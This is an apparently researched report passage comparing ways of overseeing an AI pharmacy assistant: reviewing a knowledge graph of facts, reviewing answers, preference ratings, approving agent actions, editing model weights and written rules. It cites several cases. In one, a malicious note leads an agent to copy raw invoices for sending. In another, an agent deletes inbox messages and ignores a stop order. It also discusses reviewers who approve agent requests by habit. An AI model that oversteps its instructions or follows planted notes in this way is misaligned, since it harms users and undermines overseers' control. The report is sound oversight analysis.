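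Wikidata has over 120 million items, its name for entities, and over 24,000 volunteers who check, update and expand them, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Page changes averaged about five a second and peaked at about 12 in a five-minute sample from mid-2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. At five a second, Wikidata would receive about 432,000 changes a day.

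Patrollers do not have to check most Wikidata edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes* reported in June 2026 that the software automatically marks 97.3% of edits as patrolled because they come from bots, administrators or trusted users. The remaining 2.7% would amount to about 11,700 edits a day, or 97 hours of work at half a minute each. The automatically patrolled edits resemble the automatically approved facts in the pharmacy, since the software accepts them based on who made them and nobody has to read them.

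Trokhymovych and colleagues built a program to help patrollers decide which edits to check first. It turns every change, including changes to triples, into text, and a language model scores how likely each change is to be vandalism. A second program combines these scores with information about the editor and the edit to estimate the chance that someone will undo the edit. Patrollers would have to read 29% of a test set of human edits to catch 99% of the vandalism in it, compared with 55% using Wikidata's older program. The reduction would probably be smaller for the 11,700 edits a day that patrollers face, because the test set also included edits by trusted users, which are easier to rule out.

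The new program, which has scored live edits since July 2026, also needs upkeep. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* recommends retraining it every month and calls yearly retraining critical.

The data also suggest that removals need the most attention. Editors undid 11% of the edits that added something, 29% of those that changed something and 35% of those that removed something. These rates are higher than on Wikidata as a whole because the dataset contains a larger share of undone edits, but their order is still informative. A pharmacy that carefully reviews new facts but lets any employee delete old ones would apply its strictest control to the least error-prone kind of edit.

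### When two approved facts conflict

One pharmacist might approve a 40 mg limit for simvastatin with amlodipine from an old leaflet, while another approves the 20 mg limit from the UK safety notice. Both triples match their sources, so both would pass the approval step.

A program can find such conflicts if the schema marks which relations should have only one current value. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* describes such a rule, which usually flags a set of values that all have normal rank. An editor resolves the conflict by marking the best value as preferred. The pharmacy also needs a list of relations that exclude each other, such as "can be taken with" and "contraindicated with".

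The pharmacist can then work through the conflict in this order:

1. Check whether both facts could be true. They may apply to different doses, age groups, countries or dates, in which case each needs its missing condition.
2. If both come from versions of the same source, keep the newer one and give the older one an end date.
3. If they come from different sources, use the order of authority that the senior pharmacist set in advance. A recent printing date is not enough, because a new leaflet can repeat old advice.
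4. If the conflict remains, record both claims with their sources and pass it to a second pharmacist.

Until someone settles the matter, the assistant should not state the more permissive fact. If a customer asks about the dose, it can refer them to a pharmacist, or give the stricter limit and mention that the sources disagree.

### Tracing what depended on a withdrawn fact

Removing a fact from the graph does not remove the conclusions a program has already drawn from it. When the pharmacy withdraws the mistaken triple (statins, can be taken with, clarithromycin), for example, the program should look for every derived fact whose provenance includes it, such as the one about simvastatin. If a derived fact has independent support, such as a separate check of that drug's label, it can stay. Otherwise the program suspends it and repeats the search for facts derived from it.

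To trace answers, the pharmacy has to store fact identifiers and versions with each answer. It should record every fact that the program put in the prompt, since the model may use a fact without quoting it.

The reason for withdrawing an approval determines how far back to check the model's answers. Suppose a pharmacist approved a dose limit in January, the regulator lowered it on 1 June, and the pharmacy noticed on 1 September. The answers from January to May were correct when customers read them, so the pharmacy needs to check only the last three months. If the limit had been wrong from the start, it would have to check every answer since January. The pharmacy can then contact the customers it can identify, starting with those whose answers permitted a dangerous dose.

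### Can a program keep the graph up to date?

*EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) tests how well programs can update a knowledge graph from new text. It matches 233,000 Wikipedia passages with 1.19 million changes to Wikidata, using copies of the graph from the start of each year between 2019 and 2025. In one example, a passage from January 2024 reports that Adam Peters is joining the Washington Commanders, an American football team. The program should create an entity for Peters, connect it to the team, and deprecate the triples that link Peters to a former team and Ron Rivera to the coaching job.

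The benchmark divides this work into five operations. The table shows the share of correct updates that GPT-5.1 produced exactly, with the right identifiers for every part of the triple. In the first test, a search program supplied material from the graph, and in the second, the model received the relevant material directly.

| Operation | What the program has to do | With a search | With the relevant material |
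|---|---|---|---|
| EXISTS | Recognise a fact that is already in the graph | 19.3% | 50.0% |
| ADD | Add a fact about existing entities | 12.7% | 39.4% |
| MINT+ADD | Create an entity and add a fact about it | – | – |
| INFER | Link a new entity to one that the passage does not mention | – | – |
| DEPRECATE | Mark a fact as no longer valid | 12.5% | 37.6% |

The dashes are there because new entities have no identifiers to match. On a looser measure that accepts very similar wording, GPT-5.1 with a search produced 30.6% of the MINT+ADD facts and 11.3% of the INFER facts.

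The result for DEPRECATE matters most for keeping approvals valid. With a search, the model missed seven of every eight outdated facts. Even when its material included the facts it should deprecate, it identified only 37.6% of them, and only 18.5% when Zaporojets and colleagues mixed in other triples from a search. Scores also tended to fall as the gap between the graph and the new text grew from one week to five.

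These figures measure only recall. The answer key does not list every valid update, so the benchmark cannot show how often a program would withdraw a fact that is still true. Newer models would probably do better, and safety notices usually state changes more plainly than Wikipedia passages do. Still, a pharmacy should use such a program only to propose updates for the approval step, in addition to regular checks.

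### The yearly upkeep for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy has 7,000 approved facts and 10% of them, or 700, change each year. If the changes are spread evenly and every check catches them all,

average share out of date = yearly rate of change × years between checks / 2

With yearly checks, this is 10% × 1 / 2 = 5%. With quarterly checks, it is 10% × 0.25 / 2 = 1.25%.

The pharmacy can do better by checking different kinds of fact at different intervals. Suppose 4,000 facts never change, 500 change only on known dates, and 2,500 can change without notice. The third group accounts for 500 of the 700 yearly changes. The pharmacy checks the first group every four years, each fact in the second once a year on its known date, and the third every quarter.

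| Plan | Reviews a year | Average out of date | Just before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything yearly | 7,000 | 5% (350 facts) | 10% (700) |
| Everything quarterly | 28,000 | 1.25% (about 88) | 2.5% (175) |
| Different intervals | 11,500 | 0.9% (about 63) | 1.8% (125) |

The mixed plan needs less than half as many reviews as checking everything quarterly and leaves fewer facts out of date. It depends on sorting the facts correctly, because a dose limit misplaced in the "never changes" group could stay wrong for four years.

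At the film annotators' pace, checking all 7,000 facts once takes about 74 hours, so quarterly checks would take about 294 hours a year. If the first review missed the 6.9% of facts that were false from the start, and 5% of the rest are now out of date, about 11.6% of all the facts are wrong. Quarterly checks would reduce that to about 8.1%.

Frequent checks can also remove true facts from the graph if reviewers judge every fact afresh. The simulated experts rejected 10% of true facts. If they made new, independent mistakes each quarter, only 66% of the true facts (0.9⁴) would survive a year of checks. Real reviewers would probably repeat some of their mistakes, so the loss would be smaller. The pharmacy can avoid most of it by showing reviewers the old and new passages side by side and having them withdraw a fact only if the source has changed or there is specific evidence against the fact.

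### Guarding the graph against false changes

Altered sources and malicious edits can put false facts into a graph that reviewers have already approved. The pharmacy can guard against this by limiting who can edit the graph, checking its sources and keeping reliable logs.

Any staff member could report a problem or propose a change, but only named pharmacists should be able to commit one. Removing a warning or raising a dose limit should require two of them. The extraction program needs permission only to propose facts. When someone leaves the pharmacy, their editing rights should end the same day.

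To check sources, the program should download labels and notices directly from the regulator or manufacturer and keep a copy of every version. If a document changes but its version number does not, a pharmacist should find out why before any new facts from it go forward. A short delay can help with routine updates from openly edited sources. Zaporojets and colleagues left out changes that editors quickly reversed, because these are often mistakes or vandalism. New safety warnings should not wait, since a false warning that lasts a day usually does less harm than a missing one.

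The log should let people add entries but never alter or delete them, and the pharmacy should keep a copy that graph editors cannot reach. If someone misuses an account, the pharmacy can then list every change made from it, restore the earlier versions and trace the answers that used the false facts.

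## Comparison with other forms of human oversight

Keeping an approved graph accurate takes pharmacists' time every year, which the pharmacy could use for other kinds of oversight. Pharmacists could check each answer before it goes out, rate answers to help train the model, approve an AI agent's actions, correct facts inside the model, or write rules for its conduct. Researchers have measured how well people do some of these jobs, but none of the studies cited for them also tested graph review, so differences in error rates between studies may come from the people and tasks as much as from the method.

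### Checking each answer before release

The model drafts an answer, and a pharmacist sends, edits or discards it. The pharmacist sees the customer's question and the full wording of the answer, so this check can catch a misread question, a missing dose limit or a careless tone. But the pharmacist has to check every new answer.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public judged short answers that a language model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three passages that a search program had picked, or an explanation that the same model had written but the instructions attributed to a different AI.

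The results give each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. If c is the share of correct answers that people accept and m is the share of wrong ones,

share accepted = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × m
accuracy = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × (1 − m)

Solving these for c and m gives the approximate error rates in the table.

| What people could consult | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
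|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

People who had the full article made errors at about the same rates as the simulated experts who judged triples (20% and 10%). The explanations saved time but made errors harder to notice, partly because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

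Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Results from medicine are mixed. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed actors playing patients, then drafted a diagnosis and treatment plan for a physician to edit. This took physicians about 40% less time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study. But their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%. Many drafts left little to improve, since the system's leading diagnosis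 was right in 81.7% of scenarios.

Editing a draft may take as long as writing the answer from scratch. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians took a median of 153 seconds per reply when they kept at least a tenth of the draft, and 157 seconds when they wrote the reply from scratch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports low use, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings. Drafts can also create unnecessary work. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts, and the software wrote drafts even for the 80% of messages that never got a reply.

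The log records who approved each answer, and a pharmacist can stop a bad one before it does harm. Pharmacists are most likely to miss omissions, because they have to notice something that is not there. Each correction also applies to only one answer, so the next customer's draft may repeat the error unless someone fixes its source.

### Rating answers to train the model

In preference training, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. A common formula is

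chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers with higher scores.

Raters inspect sample answers before release, and their workload does not grow with the number of customers. Their ratings can influence tone, helpfulness and the way a model gives advice, none of which can be written as a knowledge-graph triple. But the effect of each rating is spread across the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so nobody can trace an answer to a particular rating. Removing a bad rating's influence generally requires retraining the model.

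Raters can also reward a convincing mistake. They might prefer a friendly answer that says simvastatin and amlodipine are safe together to a cautious one that gives the 20 mg limit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar judgement, though not in preference training, by showing people a model's two candidate answers to difficult questions. Seeing the answers helped them when the model was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

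### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by ordering stock or emailing customers. Before a consequential action, the program pauses until a person allows or denies it. The more the agent does, the more of these decisions people have to make.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals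 with an automatic check.

People did better with everyday actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one group, 34 participants each decided whether to allow 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. They blocked 59.6% of those out-of-scope actions and spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

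A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

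They compared four ways to present such requests, with 20 volunteers for each and 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
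| The same information, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped, but even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

Reviewers may also become less strict with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. The agents' code may have improved over the same months, so the change does not prove that reviewers became careless. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

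Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. Even attentive reviewers may disagree about what to block. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers' agreement on which of 125 agent actions were risky had a kappa of only 0.52.

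Staff can use a log to trace an approved action, but they cannot always undo it. For example, they can cancel an order but cannot take back an email that a customer has read. Graph review cannot replace the approval of actions, because an agent can use a correct dose limit and still order the wrong drug.

### Changing facts inside the model

Developers can also correct what a model learned in training. With targeted editing, they try to find and change the weights that most influence what the model says about a particular fact. With fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of the new fact. In either case, a person chooses the correction and then tests the model's answers, because nobody can check the correction by reading the weights.

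The main risk is that changing one fact can damage others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* by fine-tuning four models on deliberately false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then checked facts up to five links away in a knowledge graph, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the fine-tuning.

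In about 139,000 pairs of a changed fact and a connected fact, the answer about the connected fact became wrong roughly 36% of the time. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording or a known alternative name, so some of these errors may have been harmless rewordings. Facts were most vulnerable when their answers were well-connected entities. True updates or targeted editing might do less damage, but the pharmacy could not assume that a new simvastatin limit had left its other dose limits unchanged.

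The work of correcting the model itself grows with the number of corrections and the tests each one requires. A developer can log the changes and restore an earlier version of the model, but restoring it also removes any later corrections. The log cannot show which answers relied on a changed fact. With a graph, a pharmacist can edit the simvastatin triple and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

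### Writing rules for conduct

A company can write a document describing how its model should behave, then train or prompt the model to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public examples. A pharmacy might write that its assistant should send anyone who mentions an overdose to emergency services and should never recommend a product because it is more profitable.

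People inspect general instructions before use, so one rule can cover millions of conversations. Anyone can read and revise the text, but it is hard to establish which rule, if any, led to a given answer. Inspection can miss situations that nobody foresaw and cases where the model ignores the rule. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

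Software can enforce some rules without relying on the model to obey. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision, and later approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The system blocked about 40% of all out-of-task actions, compared with about 60% when people approved every action individually. Some participants joined this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

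Enforcement also depends on recognising when a rule applies. In a separate test, a language model sorted software tools into categories, and a "never" rule did not block 14% of the tools it should have.

A triple is more specific than a rule about spending money, so a pharmacist may find it easier to decide on a triple in advance. But if reviewers escalate most candidate triples, they will postpone decisions as Yan's participants did.

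### When graph review costs less

Answer review takes time for every customer, while most of the work of graph review does not depend on how many people ask. Graph review becomes cheaper once

answers served > hours of graph review × 60 / minutes to check an answer

The first review of the pharmacy's 10,000 candidates takes 94 hours at the film annotators' pace. The upkeep plan with different intervals adds 11,500 checks a year. Checking all 7,000 approved facts once takes about 74 hours, or 38 seconds per fact, so the upkeep takes about 121 hours. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check an answer, the break-even point in the first year is

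(94 + 121) × 60 / 2 = 6,450 answers, or about 18 a day

In later years only the upkeep remains, so the figure falls to 3,630 answers a year, or about 10 a day. Including the 83 hours for rewriting faulty triples would raise the first year's figure to 8,940.

If each fact takes five minutes to review, as it might for a curator who checks research papers, the first review takes 833 hours and the upkeep 958. The break-even point is then much higher, at about 53,750 answers.

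Two minutes is a reasonable guess for a short reply, because clinicians who started from an AI draft took a median of 117 seconds, including reading the message. The first-year figure would rise from 6,450 to about 16,800 with 46 seconds instead, the time participants needed with the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

Faster checking may catch fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by limiting how many items an AI reviewer could look up, with 25 faulty drafts at each limit. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts when it could look up one item, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may respond differently to such limits.

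These calculations assume that the graph covers every question. Suppose instead that the assistant recognises when a question falls outside the graph and passes its draft answer to a pharmacist, who again takes two minutes. Graph review then saves time only on the questions it covers:

break-even point = hours of graph review × 60 / (minutes per answer × share of questions covered)

| Questions the graph covers | Answers needed, film annotators' pace | Answers needed, five minutes per fact |
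|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,450 | 53,750 |
| 75% | 8,600 | 71,700 |
| 50% | 12,900 | 107,500 |
| 25% | 25,800 | 215,000 |

A pharmacy that answers 50 questions a day answers 18,250 a year. At the faster pace, graph review would save more time than it takes in the first year if it covered half of the questions, but not if it covered a quarter. At five minutes per fact, it would not do so even if it covered every question.

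If the assistant cannot tell which questions fall outside the graph, a pharmacist has to check every answer and the saving largely disappears. Before paying for a full review, the pharmacy should therefore collect a few hundred real questions and count how many its graph could answer.

The break-even point compares the methods' costs but not their safety. A pharmacist who checks an answer sees its advice and tone as well as its facts, so reviewing only the facts may provide less protection even when it costs less.

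### The case for and against graph review

The main argument for graph review is that one correction applies to every later answer that uses the fact. If a pharmacist adds the missing dose limit to the simvastatin triple, the assistant can give the limit to everyone who asks, however they phrase the question.

One mistaken approval can affect every answer that relies on the fact. Suppose 500 customers a year ask a question that depends on the same false fact, and the pharmacist reviewing it has a 20% chance of approving it. There is a 20% chance that all 500 customers receive the false answer; otherwise, none do. If pharmacists check each answer instead, and each check independently has a 20% chance of missing the error, about 100 customers receive it. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but answer review has a 99% chance of catching the error within the first three answers, and staff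 could then fix its source. This is a good reason to check a sample of live answers even when pharmacists have approved every fact.

Supporters also value decisions that others can inspect. An outside pharmacist can look up who approved a dose limit, read the source passage and disagree. Preference ratings and changes to a model's weights do not allow such a direct check. A rushed approval looks the same in the log as a careful one, and the model can still depart from the facts it receives, but the pharmacy can measure these problems with planted errors, audits and altered copies of the graph.

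The main argument against graph review is its narrow scope. Suppose a customer writes, "My mother has been confused since she started her new tablets. What should I do?" No triple contains the answer. The assistant has to ask which tablets, consider how urgent the problem is and perhaps tell the customer to call an ambulance. Supporters can reply that the assistant should pass such questions to a pharmacist. That is sensible, but each question it passes on weakens the financial case for the graph.

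Approved facts can also support bad reasoning or a harmful aim. An assistant could mention the side effects of a cheap painkiller and only the benefits of an expensive one, and each statement would match an approved triple. A pharmacist who checked single answers might miss this too, because the bias shows only across many conversations. To find it, someone would have to compare the assistant's answers about different products. If the assistant could place orders, the pharmacy would also need to limit its actions.

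Graph review leaves the other checks with less to do only if the people who make those checks stay alert. In Yan's experiment, participants who had set rules in advance approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Those who decided on every action individually approved 40%, and those in a third group, where a model handled some actions automatically, approved 46%. The participants with rules may have assumed that the rules had already removed the worst requests, although the experiment does not establish the reason. Pharmacists who know that a colleague has approved every fact could become less alert in the same way.

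The case for graph review is strong for dose limits and contraindications, which many customers ask about and a pharmacist can check against a source, but weak for personal advice, where the right answer depends on details the customer has not yet given.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

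- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028.

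EU lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and merely bought time.

Whether the pharmacy's assistant would count as high-risk depends on its purpose. A tool that only repeats information from leaflets may fall outside both groups. Software that recommends doses to individual patients may count as a medical device, which could bring it under the rules for regulated products.

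For a high-risk system, graph review before use would probably not be enough alone. A pharmacist who only approves triples in advance can neither notice that the assistant has later misread a question nor override its answer. However, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. The pharmacy could combine graph review with trained staff who monitor a sample of live answers, correct bad ones, and can switch the assistant off. The graph would help these staff because provenance makes an answer easier to interpret and withdrawing a false fact changes later answers. The remaining standards may settle how much monitoring is sufficient.

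### The six methods side by side

| Method | What people inspect, and when | How the work grows | What staff can trace and undo | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph review | Single facts, before any question | With the number of facts and how often they change | The source and approver of each fact; one correction changes later answers | Wrong approvals, missing facts, bad reasoning, advice, tone, intentions and actions |
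| Answer review | The full answer, before the customer sees it | With every answer | Who approved each answer; a correction fixes only that answer | Omissions, convincing errors and patterns across many answers |
| Preference ratings | Sample answers, during training | With the number of ratings and rounds of training | The ratings, but not their effect on a particular answer; removing that effect generally means training again | Errors that raters cannot see, and unfamiliar questions |
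| Action approval | A proposed action, just before it happens | With every action that needs permission | Who approved each action; some actions are irreversible | Harm that builds up over several steps, and requests that people approve by habit |
| Changing facts in the weights | The correction beforehand and test answers afterwards | With the number of corrections and tests | The list of changes, but not which answers relied on them; staff can restore an older version | Damage to other facts that nobody tested |
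| Written rules | General instructions, before use | With the number of rules and tests | The text and its revisions, but rarely the rule behind an answer | Unforeseen situations, and rules that the model ignores or misapplies |
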